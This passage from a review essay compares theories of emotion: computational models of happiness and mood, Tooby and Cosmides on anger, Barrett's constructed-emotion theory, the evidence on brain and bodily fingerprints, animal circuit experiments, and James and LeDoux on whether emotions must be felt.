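Scheutz (2002) similarly argues in *Agents with or without Emotions?* that simple emotion-like states could control a robot efficiently when time, memory or energy is short. This reasoning suits fear better than grief or regret, which seem to make people think more. A mind that could think fast enough would not need emotions to save effort, but Simon's and Oatley and Johnson-Laird's reasons for having them would still apply if it pursued several goals in an unpredictable world.

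### An equation for happiness

None of these theories predicts how happy a particular person will be at a particular moment. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tried to do that with a gambling game. Twenty-six people chose 150 times between a certain sum and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were at that moment. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they were no happier at the end than at the beginning. Their happiness depended much more on whether things had recently gone better than expected, and the researchers' equation describes how:

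Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CR(j) + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EV(j) + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPE(j)

Each sum covers every trial *j* from the first to the current one, *t*. CR is the certain reward, if the person chose it. EV is the gamble's expected value, here the average of its two outcomes, if they chose the gamble instead. RPE is the reward prediction error, the amount the gamble paid minus its expected value. The baseline is w₀, and the other three weights are the person's sensitivity to each kind of event. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of an event's effect that remains after each further trial. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had about 8% of the effect of a pound won on the current trial.

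Suppose a player has a baseline of 50 on a 100-point scale and a forgetting factor of 0.6. Each pound of certain reward adds 5 points, each pound of expected value adds 4, and each pound of prediction error adds 8. These numbers are illustrative, but the results do show a larger weight on prediction errors than on expected value.

| Trial | What happens | New effect | Left over from before | Happiness |
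|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gambles on £2 or nothing, wins £2 | (4 × 1) + (8 × 1) = 12 | 0 | 62 |
| 2 | Takes a certain £0.50 | 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 | 59.7 |
| 3 | Gambles on £2 or nothing, wins nothing | (4 × 1) − (8 × 1) = −4 | 0.6 × 9.7 = 5.8 | 51.8 |

The player loses no money on the third gamble, yet happiness drops by about eight points. If the alternative had been losing £2, the expected value would have been −£1. Winning nothing would then have produced a prediction error of +£1, and happiness would have been 59.8.

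The equation accounted for 47% of the variation in a person's ratings on average. This somewhat overstates how well it predicts ratings, because the researchers fitted five numbers separately for each person. When they used the weights from this experiment to predict ratings in their other experiments, it accounted for less, with medians above 23%. The general pattern also appeared among 18,420 people who played a phone version. In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (2021), Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues mostly confirmed it in an independent replication with 50 people, having registered their main analysis in advance.

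In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a term for gradual drift in mood. Their version accounted for 64% to 69% of the variation in three non-clinical samples and 47% in a clinical one. In the non-clinical samples, people with more depression-specific symptoms reacted less to prediction errors and people with more anxiety-specific symptoms reacted more, though both correlations were weak.

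What kind of surprise matters is less certain. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness varied with errors in predicting how likely a reward was, but not with errors in predicting its size, although size affected people's choices. This suggests happiness may track how well someone is learning about their surroundings. The equation also leaves out other people. *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* reports two studies in which a partner's winnings accounted for 5% to 6% of the variation in a player's happiness, compared with 16% to 20% for the player's own winnings.

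The equation has a more basic gap as an account of how happiness could control anything, because it produces a happiness rating but never uses it. Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area involved in reward, followed the same quantities as happiness and correlated with later ratings. But they did not find that events influenced happiness through this activity, and they suggested this might be because players had nothing to learn from their surprises.

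### Mood as momentum

A later paper, *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016), argues that mood represents momentum, meaning whether things in general are getting better or worse. For example, an animal might be learning which trees bear the most fruit. If rain has made all the trees more fruitful, learning about each one separately wastes time. The animal gets one pleasant surprise after another, and its mood improves. In a good mood, it takes each new fruit to be better than it is, so its expectations rise faster.

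*Navigating Uncertainty* sets out a version by Eldar and Yael Niv that comes down to three rules:

- perceived reward = actual reward × f^mood
- new expectation = old expectation + α × (perceived reward − old expectation)
- new mood = old mood + η × (surprise − old mood)

Mood runs from −1 to 1, α sets how fast expectation changes, η sets how fast mood changes, and *f* is the strength of the bias. A final step, omitted here, keeps mood within its limits. Suppose an animal expects 8 fruits from a tree and finds 10, with α at 0.2 and *f* at 1.5. In a neutral mood, its expectation rises by 0.4. With a mood of 0.5, the 10 fruits count as about 12.2, and the expectation rises by about 0.85, roughly twice as much. The larger increase helps if spring is bringing more fruit, but it misleads the animal if the first few trees had more fruit by chance.

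Eldar and colleagues describe a slot machine experiment that gives evidence of the bias. Participants played one set of machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set that paid out about equally often. Afterwards, those who had won preferred the second set, which they had played in a good mood, and those who had lost preferred the first. This happened among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, so it is weaker evidence about how mood works in everyone else.

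The same bias can make moods escalate. A person in a bad mood sees outcomes as worse than they are, so they are disappointed more often and their mood worsens, until their expectations are low enough to stop the decline. Ordinary outcomes then come as pleasant surprises, and the cycle can reverse. Eldar and colleagues suggest that bipolar disorder may involve such swings, which can occur without any change in the person's circumstances. The decline depends on mood distorting the surprises that in turn affect mood. *Navigating Uncertainty* defines surprise as the actual reward minus the expected reward, so in its version mood can affect surprise only through expectations.

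### Anger and the weight of another person's welfare

In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, anger is a response to a blocked plan. But a bus passenger may be furious if someone steps on their foot deliberately and forgiving if it happens because the bus lurched, though the pain is the same. An apology can also end the anger without unblocking the plan.

Tooby and Cosmides propose that the mind stores internal regulatory variables, which are quantities its programs use to make decisions. People need not be aware of them. One variable estimates how closely related someone is. For siblings, the mind bases this estimate partly on how long the two lived together as children and, if the sibling is younger, on having seen one's mother care for them as a baby. One program uses the estimate to decide how much to help the sibling, and another uses it to prevent sexual interest. A stored variable can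 be about one person and affect only the programs that use it, whereas a broadcast reaches the whole mind and is about nothing in particular.

The variable behind anger is the welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight one person gives to another's welfare compared with their own. Suppose a neighbour's loud party benefits him by 3 and harms you by 10. If he gives your welfare a weight of 0.2, he counts your loss as 2 and holds the party. If the weight is 0.5, he counts your loss as 5 and doesn't.

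According to Tooby and Cosmides, people get angry when they see evidence that someone gives too little weight to their welfare, such as causing them a large loss for a small benefit. Anger then leads them to threaten harm or an end to cooperation in order to raise that weight. It also lowers the weight they give to the offender's welfare, so that they waste less effort on a poor partner. An accident doesn't show that the offender gives them too little weight, and a sincere apology is evidence that the weight has risen.

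The threat fails if the offender would lose less by letting cooperation end than by treating the angry person better. It can also improve the offender's behaviour only when others are watching. Tooby and Cosmides think people keep one weight for those occasions and another for when they are unobserved, and a frightened neighbour might raise only the first.

If the theory is right, people in angry arguments should stress how much the offence harmed them, how little the offender gained and how valuable their own cooperation is. Tooby and Cosmides report that studies by their own group support these predictions. But anyone trying to win an argument might say the same things, so the support for a stored variable is indirect.

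### How much of an emotion is in the signal

One of Oatley and Johnson-Laird's examples helps us judge what such signals explain. Xavier promises to feed Yolande's cat while she is away. He forgets until a day before she returns, when he remembers with a pounding heart and runs to her house. The cat has gone, and his anxiety turns into remorse.

An interrupt explains why Xavier drops his work, and a broadcast explains why he stays preoccupied and miserable for the rest of the day. Neither signal carries any information about the cat or the promise. In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's account, the broadcast supplies only sadness. It becomes remorse because Xavier realizes that Yolande will think him untrustworthy and can no longer think of himself as someone she can trust. The happiness equation captures even less, since remorse, disappointment and anger could all move the slider to the same place.

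The signals therefore explain an emotion's urgency and duration better than what it is about. They also don't account for the feeling itself. Simon assumed that feelings come from sensing the body's arousal and then largely ignored them. Rutledge and colleagues asked people how they felt, but an equation that predicts their answers does not explain why being happy feels like anything.

Scheutz warned researchers against using emotion words too freely for a machine's states. A robot might have one state labelled "disappointment" that leads to another labelled "sadness", but if these are only two settings of a simple mechanism, they share only their names with the human states. In his view, a word such as "disappointment" applies only to a certain kind of mind, much as "forgetting" applies only to something with a memory. To be disappointed, a system must be able to imagine how things might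 turn out, judge how likely or desirable that would be, and compare it with what happened.

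## The view that emotions are built from concepts, and whether emotions come in stable packages

Scheutz tied disappointment to a certain kind of mind, and constructionists do the same for every emotion. The best-developed version of their view is the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, in which a brain makes each instance of fear using concepts it has learned.

### How a brain could make an instance of fear

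Barrett and Lida, in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields*, start from the problem that every brain has to infer the causes of what it senses, because the senses deliver only the effects. A pounding heart might come from danger, coffee, or a steep flight of stairs. Waiting for certainty would be slow and waste energy, so the brain constantly predicts what will happen next from past situations that resemble the present one.

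On this account, when the walker hears footsteps at night, the brain assembles several predictions from parts of past experiences, perhaps earlier walks home, a scene in a film or a parent's warning. Each prediction includes an action, the bodily changes that would support it and the sensations that should follow. The brain then settles on the prediction that best fits the signals from the ears, eyes and heart. Where the prediction doesn't fit, the brain can correct it, which is how it learns. If the prediction comes from past instances of fear, the pounding heart becomes part of a new instance of fear, whereas the same heartbeat would be exertion if the prediction came from memories of running for a bus.

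In the program view, evaluation comes first, but Barrett and Lida think preparation for action comes first. In their account, the signals that prepare a movement also predict how it will feel, and the walker's experience arises from those predictions. The thought "this is dangerous" describes the experience but does not cause it.

A concept, in this theory, is a way of treating different things as alike for some purpose. A dandelion is a weed to a gardener, an ingredient to someone making a salad and a flower to someone picking a bouquet. Barrett and Lida hold that the brain builds emotion concepts in the same way, to suit the occasion. Their examples include fear of starving in the woods, of a rollercoaster, of a bee sting, of rejection by a lover and of accidentally hurting a friend. These need not share a heart rate, a movement or a pattern of brain activity. "Fear" refers to a population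 of varied instances, much as biologists since Darwin have treated a species as a population of varied individuals. An average can summarize a population without matching any member of it, just as the average American household had 2.53 people in 2020 although no actual household did.

Scarantino could agree with much of this, but Barrett denies that instances of an emotion share even an aim. An angry person may want to remove an obstacle, punish someone, win a competition, feel part of a group or avoid harm by looking powerful. In *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion*, Barrett argues that theorists who define anger by its function, including Cosmides and Tooby, have picked one of these goals rather than discovered that it defines anger.

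Barrett used to treat feelings of pleasantness and arousal as raw material that people turned into emotions by categorizing it. In the current version of her theory, pleasantness and arousal are summaries that the brain computes while it categorizes. They can differ between two instances of the same emotion, so anger can be pleasant.

The best argument for the theory is that it requires few mechanisms specific to emotion. Most psychologists already accept that the brain constructs memories and perceptions out of general processes, and Barrett asks why emotions should be different. The theory also explains why variation would be useful. A person who freezes in anger needs a different heart rate from one who shouts, and a brain that fitted the body to the action would waste less energy than one that produced a standard anger response every time. Barrett and Lida add that biological systems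 often have several ways of doing the same job. When researchers remove a gene from a line of animals, up to 30% of the animals still develop the trait it was supposed to produce. Similarly, a brain that could produce fear in several ways would be more likely to keep producing it if one of them failed.

### How a culture could add an emotion

Barrett and Lida think that people inherit emotion concepts mainly from their culture. One example is *song*, the Ifaluk word for a kind of moral admonition. A child might hear adults use it when an aunt scolds a cousin for not sharing food, and again when a neighbour refuses to speak to someone who has been careless with a canoe. The two events look different, but hearing the same word for both can lead the child to find something they share. Later, when somebody else breaks a rule, the child's brain can draw on those events to prepare an action, adjust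 the body and make sense of the result. The child then has an instance of *song*, and younger children learn from watching it. On this account, the word helps create the emotion as well as naming it.

Barrett and Lida compare this to language. Infants become better at hearing the speech sounds used around them and lose the ability to hear some others. In both cases, genes supply a brain that can learn, and much of what it learns comes from other people.

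The direct evidence supports less than the theory claims. Barrett and Lida cite experiments in which children learned new emotional meanings for facial movements in as little as 12 minutes, but learning to interpret someone else's face is less than acquiring a new emotion. To demonstrate that people had acquired one, researchers would have to show that learning a word like *song* changes how they act and regulate their bodies when someone breaks a rule.

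Evidence of that kind would still not refute the program view, since people might learn programs too. The two views differ over what happens after learning. A learned program would coordinate the same processes by the same rules each time its trigger appeared, whereas on Barrett's theory the brain assembles each instance of an emotion afresh from whichever past events seem most relevant.

The theory is stricter than the program view about which creatures have emotions. A scientist who sees a fly freeze, a rat run and a person gasp may call all three afraid because they seem to be protecting themselves. Barrett and Lida doubt that the brain of a fly or a rat can represent anything as abstract as the goal of protection. If it cannot, the scientist is applying a category, "fear", that the animal does not have. They also say that other animals can compute features that humans cannot. A creature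 that could group situations abstractly enough by such features might form emotion categories that no human could learn.

### The prediction on which the views differ

Barrett and Westlin turn the question of whether some emotions are "basic" into testable questions. The first is whether an observer could identify an emotion from a unique, coordinated set of changes in the body, face, posture and voice, which psychologists often call a fingerprint. According to *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020), some theorists expect one pattern for each emotion and treat departures from it as noise, while others expect only a typical pattern that is good enough to identify the emotion.

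A fingerprint for an emotion has to be both consistent and specific. A faster heartbeat would be a consistent sign of fear if it occurred in every episode of fear. It would be specific only if it did not also occur in anger, joy or disgust. If emotions are fixed programs, as Ekman proposes, they should have fingerprints, whereas Barrett's theory predicts that researchers will not find any.

### Brain imaging

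For years many neuroscientists associated fear with the amygdala, disgust with the insula, anger with the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness with the anterior cingulate cortex. *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012) tested these associations by combining nearly a hundred imaging studies published between 1990 and 2007. Participants in these studies had either experienced one of five emotions or perceived it in someone else. For each point in the brain, the researchers checked whether studies of one emotion reported activity within 10 millimetres of it more often than studies of the others did.

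Some regions responded more often to one emotion than to the rest, but every region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other, so none was specific. Lindquist and colleagues note in their supplementary materials that several earlier meta-analyses had found the amygdala consistently active in studies of fear, again with little specificity. They interpret the amygdala as helping to detect important things in the surroundings. Frightening things are usually important, but many other things are too.

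This is strong evidence against a separate region for each emotion, but much weaker evidence against programs. A program that coordinates hearing, memory, goals and heart rate should involve many regions, and two such programs should share most of them. The analysis also would not distinguish two groups of cells a few millimetres apart, even if one caused flight and the other attack. Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that their own hypothesis had "more flexible empirical requirements" than the one they rejected.

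### Heart rate, sweat and breathing

Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) ran the largest test of bodily fingerprints in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* They searched for laboratory experiments that had induced an emotion in healthy adults and measured the autonomic nervous system, which controls the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. From 1,203 records, they kept about 200 studies. For each study, they calculated how far a measure such as heart rate had moved from its resting level.

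| Condition | Studies | Measured changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 76 | 286 |
| Fear | 47 | 111 |
| Happiness | 26 | 99 |
| Sadness | 29 | 87 |
| Disgust | 16 | 51 |
| Neutral | 53 | 105 |

Emotions clearly affected the body. Across the five emotions, 59.4% of the measures increased on average. But the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied from study to study. In 54% of cases, random differences between samples left at least 30% of that variation unexplained. The method of inducing the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of the variation.

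Barrett cautions in *Variation is the norm* that the lack of a distinct bodily fingerprint for each emotion does not mean that emotions are illusions or that bodily responses are random. She explains the variation by proposing that the body prepares for whatever action the situation requires. Siegel and colleagues showed that the responses vary, but they could not test this explanation because few of the studies they analyzed had varied the details of the situation or measured how much energy the participants needed.

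Emotions induced in the laboratory may also be poor examples. People watching a frightening film have nothing to run away from. If fear raises or lowers the heart rate depending on whether running would help, a film might not clearly do either. The psychologist Robert Levenson has argued that fingerprints appear only when the emotion is strong enough. Siegel and colleagues' finding about induction methods counts against this, but only for the intensities that ethics committees allow researchers to induce.

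An earlier review by Sylvia Kreibig reached a more favourable conclusion about fingerprints. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, Kreibig examined 134 studies and found that in most of them anger had the same effects on the body: the heart sped up, its rhythm became less variable and diastolic blood pressure rose. Siegel and colleagues object that Kreibig gave small studies as much weight as large ones. Even without that problem, a consistent response to anger is not enough for a fingerprint, because the response must also distinguish anger from other emotions. A frightened person may well have a faster heart and higher blood pressure too.

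### Telling emotions apart with a classifier

A combination of measurements might identify an emotion even if no single one does. Researchers test this with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples which combination of measurements goes with each label. The best-known attempt using brain activity is *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), which drew on 148 imaging studies of fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness. Its model correctly identified the emotion from a study's pattern of activity 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy for individual emotions ranged from 43% to 86%.

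The patterns covered many brain systems, including ones for attention, memory and perception, so this result is compatible with Lindquist and colleagues' failure to find a special region for any emotion. But it is a problem for the view that the instances of an emotion have nothing in common in the brain. The patterns were detectable even though the studies used different people, scanners and methods.

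Constructionists reply that a classifier can succeed without finding anything that the instances of an emotion share. Suppose the brain has ten sites. Each instance of anger activates any two of the first five, and each instance of fear activates any two of the last five. The average pattern for anger is then weak activity at all of the first five. A classifier that used this average would sort every instance correctly, even though the average is a statistical summary that matches no single instance, just as no household has 2.53 people.

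That is a good reason not to call the average a "signature" of anger. But it doesn't explain why anger draws on the first five sites and fear on the last five. A program theorist could answer that two different mechanisms produce this difference.

*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (2020) warns that researchers usually begin with the categories they hope to find, then choose films or music that separate those categories as clearly as possible. A classifier trained on the results may only recover the distinctions the researchers put in. Similarly, if studies of disgust tended to show pictures while studies of sadness tended to ask for memories, the 2015 model could partly have learned to tell pictures from memories. It also classified the averaged results of whole studies, which is easier than classifying one person's emotion on one occasion.

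Classifiers from different laboratories often rely on different bodily patterns for the same emotions. Siegel and colleagues describe two experiments that used the same music and films to induce emotions. Each produced a classifier that could tell the emotions apart using bodily responses, but the two had learned different patterns. Barrett considers this kind of inconsistency strong evidence that no stable pattern exists.

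Del Giudice (2024), in *Evolutionary Emotion Research at the Crossroads*, thinks this inference is a mistake. Researchers build classifiers to predict well, and many methods distort the pattern by design to improve prediction. Two models trained on nearly the same data can be equally accurate and look quite different. He is right that we learn little about the emotions by comparing the patterns. Testing each classifier on the other laboratory's data would be more informative, because both should succeed if there is a shared structure.

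### Switching states on in animals

Classifiers can only show that brain activity and emotion are correlated, but in animals, researchers can alter brain activity and observe the effect. Panksepp (2011), in *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences*, reviews experiments in which electrical stimulation of evolutionarily old regions deep in the brain produced strong emotional behaviour without prior training. He distinguishes seven systems, which he names SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC/GRIEF and PLAY. Electrical stimulation is imprecise, however, because an electrode activates every kind of cell near its tip.

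Newer experiments use light to activate only cells that carry a particular gene. Kunwar and colleagues, in *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state* (2015), did this in mice with one type of cell in the hypothalamus, a small brain region that also regulates hunger and hormones. The mice froze, or burst into running and jumping. Stronger stimulation had stronger effects, the defensive behaviour outlasted the light, and the mice learned new defensive reactions from the experience.

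Lin and colleagues had already found that stimulating a neighbouring group of cells with light could make male mice attack other males, females and even inanimate objects (*Functional identification of an aggression locus in the mouse hypothalamus*, 2011). Nair and colleagues recorded from the same area and found a pattern of activity that grew as a mouse's aggression escalated and took more than 50 seconds to fade (*An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, 2023).

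These results are close to what the program view predicts. One small set of cells produces several movements that serve one purpose, and the state continues after its cause has gone. Del Giudice gives another example, the medial preoptic area of the rodent hypothalamus. It receives information about the touch, sound and smell of pups and about nearby predators, and it coordinates parental behaviour by sending signals to many other regions. Coordinating centres therefore exist for at least some behaviours that matter to survival.

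Barrett and Lida point out how much a rodent's response to threat varies. In a chamber with several arms, a rodent avoids the place where it met an uncertain threat, but it keeps returning there when it can roam freely. It freezes if confined. If the threat is certain and there is no escape, it kicks bedding at the threat or jumps on it and bites. Different circuits support these responses, and even defensive attacks on a cat and on a dominant rat depend on different circuits.

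This is a good argument against a single fear circuit, but not against fear programs. Cosmides and Tooby's theory requires distinct circuits for distinct problems, and a cat that wants to eat the rat poses a different problem from a rival that wants the rat's territory.

Barrett's more basic objection is that scientists who shock a rat and measure freezing learn about fear only if they have already decided that shocks cause fear and fear causes freezing. This limits what we can learn from the mouse experiments about the human category "fear". But it doesn't make the lasting, coordinated state less real, and Kunwar and colleagues' result would be just as interesting if the state had another name.

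The human evidence is less consistent. Barrett and Lida cite cases in which stimulating the same neurons produced different emotional experiences on different occasions. Findings about hypothalamic cells in mice are also poor evidence about guilt or gratitude, which may depend much more on learning.

### A state that outlasts a puff of air

Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, looked for a mechanism that humans and mice might share. They used puffs of air to the eye as an unpleasant stimulus that they could repeat safely and time precisely. People described the puffs as unpleasant. They blinked at once and then kept their eyes partly closed for longer. Mice closed their eyes in the same two stages. After a series of puffs, the mice were also less interested in a reward, which suggests that the effect went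 beyond eye closure.

The researchers then gave both species ketamine, a drug that can make people feel detached from what is happening to them. The quick blink remained, but the longer closure shrank. People still noticed the puffs but mostly stopped finding them unpleasant.

The team recorded brain activity in hospital patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Fourteen completed the experiment and seven met the criteria for inclusion. In mice, the team recorded from thousands of single neurons. A puff produced a fast signal across most of the brain in both species, followed by slower activity that persisted. Ketamine shortened the persistent activity and largely spared the fast signal, although in the patients it also weakened some fast responses in networks involved in emotion and attention.

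In mice, the persistent activity built up over eight puffs and took tens of seconds to fade. Kauvar and colleagues reproduced the effect of ketamine in a simple model by changing only how quickly the activity decayed. For illustration, if each puff adds one unit of activity and half of the total remains when the next puff arrives, the total approaches two units by the eighth puff. If only a tenth remains, the total never gets much above 1.1, and no lasting state develops even though every puff registers. Models in which ketamine made each puff's signal smaller or slower fit the recordings less well.

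The fast signal resembles Oatley and Johnson-Laird's internal broadcast, and the slow activity resembles the mode that follows it. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether emotions come in separate packages, because it studied only one unpleasant state. To show that they do, researchers would have to compare that state with fear, anger or disgust and find different persistent patterns.

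Evidence also suggests that the mechanism is not specific to emotion. A neutral tone produced persistent activity in mice too, though it was briefer, and ketamine shortened that as well. The drug also sped up the brain's spontaneous activity when there was no puff or tone. A constructionist could accept all of this as a description of how any brain keeps important information active.

### Programs that vary with context

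Del Giudice argues that program theorists should have expected variation. A program's function and the way it processes information should stay the same, while its effects should differ between situations and between people. On this view, Siegel and colleagues were wrong to look for stability in the effects.

Like Sznycer and colleagues, he suspects that an everyday word may cover several programs. If "anger" includes one response to a blocked path and another to a betrayal, averaging the two will make anger look less orderly than either response alone. He also expects different programs to overlap in brain imaging, because they coordinate many of the same systems and some of them probably evolved from a common ancestor.

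Del Giudice's own objection to Barrett's theory is that models of the brain as a predicting machine explain perception well but have trouble explaining motivation. A theory of fear has to explain why the walker wants to get away, and it isn't obvious how a good prediction about footsteps could create that desire. Barrett answers that the brain predicts in order to manage the body's energy. This explains why the walker would want food and rest, but it needs more work before it can explain jealousy or the wish for revenge.

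The reply that context explains the variation is plausible, and for fear it is probably right, but it could excuse any result. Del Giudice quotes a paper by Sznycer and Cohen which says that a program may make its effects rise and fall together in some contexts but not in others. Unless theorists specify those contexts beforehand, either outcome fits the theory. Splitting an emotion into several programs has the same drawback, because a theorist can always split it again. Barrett complained in 2017 that defenders of the traditional view respond to failure by inventing finer types of emotion, blaming outside influences or asking for better experiments. Del Giudice concedes that no theory yet specifies how much variation it predicts, and he calls for computer models of emotional responses that would do so.

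Constructionists are in a similar position, and Del Giudice notes that they benefit from it because any variation seems to support their view. Siegel and colleagues stated in advance what each view predicted. For their own, they allowed either that an emotion would have no unique pattern or that it would have one that was only a statistical summary, so only a lack of variation could have counted against it. Barrett and Lida say that findings for and against the traditional view are all consistent with theirs. They also dismiss as meaningless the question of what makes an instance of fear an instance of fear, which makes it hard to show that their theory is wrong about fear.

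Researchers could run a better test by exposing people to the same threat in a virtual building, once with an open door and once with a locked one. A program theorist should predict that movement and heart rate will differ, while what people notice, remember and want will change in the same way both times. Barrett's theory suggests that even those changes should depend on each person's history, and should differ between people who grew up with different emotion concepts.

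Program theorists would also need a rule for when to divide an emotion in two. One possible rule, based on the rat's separate circuits for attacking cats and attacking rivals, is to divide an emotion only when there is evidence of separate mechanisms that is independent of the variation they are meant to explain. In rodents, experimenters can switch the relevant cells on and off, so the program view already makes predictions that could fail. For human anger, the view will be hard to refute until someone builds the models Del Giudice asks for.

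## Whether an emotion must be felt

Researchers can make a mouse freeze or run by switching on a few cells in its hypothalamus, but they cannot tell from this whether the mouse feels afraid. *My Fear Is Not, and Never Will Be, Your Fear* (2022) observes that most researchers now accept that animals have emotions, and disagree mainly about whether they have feelings. That agreement depends on defining an emotion as something that need not be felt, a definition William James would have rejected.

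### James's subtraction

In his 1884 essay *What is an Emotion?*, James asks readers to imagine a strong emotion and then take away every sensation of its bodily symptoms. Rage without the heat in the chest, the clenched teeth and the urge to act becomes a calm judgment that somebody deserves punishment. Grief without sobs or a pang in the chest becomes only the knowledge that something deplorable has happened. James concludes that the bodily sensations make these states emotional.

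William James believed that each emotion alters many parts of the body, including blood vessels, glands and muscles that do not visibly move, and that people feel every one of these changes, at least dimly. He limited his argument to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, and accepted that solving a problem can be a delight without quickening the pulse. He thought humans cannot conceive of having a disembodied emotion, but he did not consider such an emotion a contradiction.

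Some people told James they had tried the exercise and disagreed with him. He thought they had misunderstood it, for example by assuming he wanted them to look at something funny without laughing. This reply is weak because people whose introspection gives a different result have little reason to accept an argument that relies on introspection.

A more serious limitation is that James asks only what would be left in consciousness. An emotion program could change what a person notices, remembers and wants without the person being aware of most of what it does, so the exercise would not reveal it. The argument therefore does not show that emotions are experiences, though it may explain what makes an experience emotional.

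James described something like these programs. He compared each living creature to a lock that only certain keys in its surroundings will open, and he thought that situations can set off bodily reactions before any idea of danger arises. As a boy of seven or eight, for example, he stirred a bucket of horse's blood with a stick, feeling nothing but curiosity, and fainted. A program theorist could accept all of this, but James kept the word "emotion" for the experience of the reaction.

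His view also makes it hard to explain how people justify their emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can defend their anger by citing another person's contemptuous tone, but nobody can justify the taste of chocolate.

Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, treats the judgment James had left over as the essential part of anger. He argues from the fact that people can regulate their emotions. If a woman can calm her body and her feelings and still be angry with a colleague who wronged her, neither the bodily changes nor the feelings are essential to anger. Vaidya concludes that a machine able to make the right judgment could be angry, but not in a rage, because he thinks rage has to be felt. James could answer that the calm woman is only disposed to be angry, just as the sleeping woman is only disposed to fear dogs.

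### Survival circuits and conscious fear

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux reaches a conclusion close to James's from research on rats. In the standard experiment, a rat hears a tone just before a shock and later freezes when it hears the tone alone. LeDoux and others traced this reaction through the amygdala. One part of it receives information about the tone, and another sends the signals that produce freezing and the accompanying bodily changes. Many people concluded that the amygdala was the brain's "fear centre".

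LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, argues that the brain sends information about a threat along two routes. One leads to a defensive survival circuit, which includes the amygdala and controls behaviour and the body. The other leads to circuits in the cortex that help to assemble the conscious experience of fear. When someone sees a snake and freezes, in his view, the snake causes both the freezing and the feeling of fear, and the feeling does not cause the freezing. LeDoux therefore wants to keep the word "fear" for the experience and to rename "fear conditioning" as "threat conditioning".

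Several findings suggest that emotional responses and conscious feelings can occur separately. When researchers show people threatening images too briefly for them to notice, the amygdala and the body respond, but the people report no fear, even when pressed. Threats have similar effects on patients with blindsight, whose brain damage leaves them able to respond to things they are not aware of seeing. Some patients with a damaged amygdala can still feel emotions.

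LeDoux thinks conscious fear requires interpretation because people can be afraid of so many things. A stranded climber may fear dying of hunger, thirst or cold, and an office worker may fear losing a job. No single innate circuit detects all of these. In his theory, the brain combines what it senses with memories of similar situations and the effects of any active survival circuit. The person becomes conscious of the result when areas at the front of the brain represent it again. His theory resembles constructionism, except that it includes innate circuits for defence.

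In his theory, all organisms face danger, but not all of them feel fear. Bacteria move away from harmful molecules, but he sees no reason to call them afraid. He thinks some animals probably have conscious experiences, but that these differ from human ones. The frontal areas he considers most important are less developed in other primates, and most other mammals largely lack them.

The evidence supports LeDoux's claim that defensive reactions and reported fear are separable, but it cannot settle which should be called "fear". LeDoux now reserves emotion words for conscious feelings, though he used to call both emotions, one implicit and the other explicit. Scarantino, in *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?*, recommends the opposite rule, that emotion words should refer only to states that motivate behaviour, whether or not anyone feels them.

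LeDoux defends his rule partly on the grounds that the other one causes confusion. When scientists compared a circuit for freezing in flies to mammalian "fear" circuits, they encouraged journalists to conclude that flies have feelings like ours. He also blames the neglect of subjective experience for the limited success of treatments for mental disorders. A drug that makes rats freeze less, for instance, might calm a patient's bodily reactions without reducing the dread. These are good reasons to be careful with emotion words, but they do not require a ban. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (2025) notes that some researchers write "fear-like" to avoid implying anything about an animal's experience.

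### Recognizing an emotion by its features

The biologist David Anderson and the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs would rather keep the word "emotion" and treat feeling as a separate question. *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (2014), their paper, defines an emotion as a central state of the nervous system that a stimulus triggers and that causes behaviour, bodily changes and changes in thinking. In humans, a feeling is one of its several effects. They propose recognizing such states in any animal by certain features.

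| Feature | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | The state varies in strength, and a stronger state may bring different behaviour | An octopus camouflages itself from a distant threat but squirts ink and flees from a near one |
| Valence | States come in opposites, with opposite behaviour | A male fruit fly extends one wing sideways to court and raises both to threaten |
| Persistence | The state outlasts its trigger | Fruit flies stay restless after repeated puffs of air |
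| Generalization | The state changes responses to other things | Honeybees become more pessimistic about an ambiguous smell after a vigorous shaking |

"Valence" here refers to opposed kinds of behaviour and does not imply that anything feels pleasant or unpleasant.

These features separate emotions from reflexes. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, describes neurons in crayfish and squid that trigger an escape. The escape either happens or does not, ends quickly and depends on a narrow range of stimuli. An emotion state can respond to many kinds of evidence and produce many kinds of behaviour. Unlike Tooby and Cosmides, Adolphs excludes hunger from the emotions because it is not about anything in the surroundings, though he admits such boundaries are partly a matter of labels.

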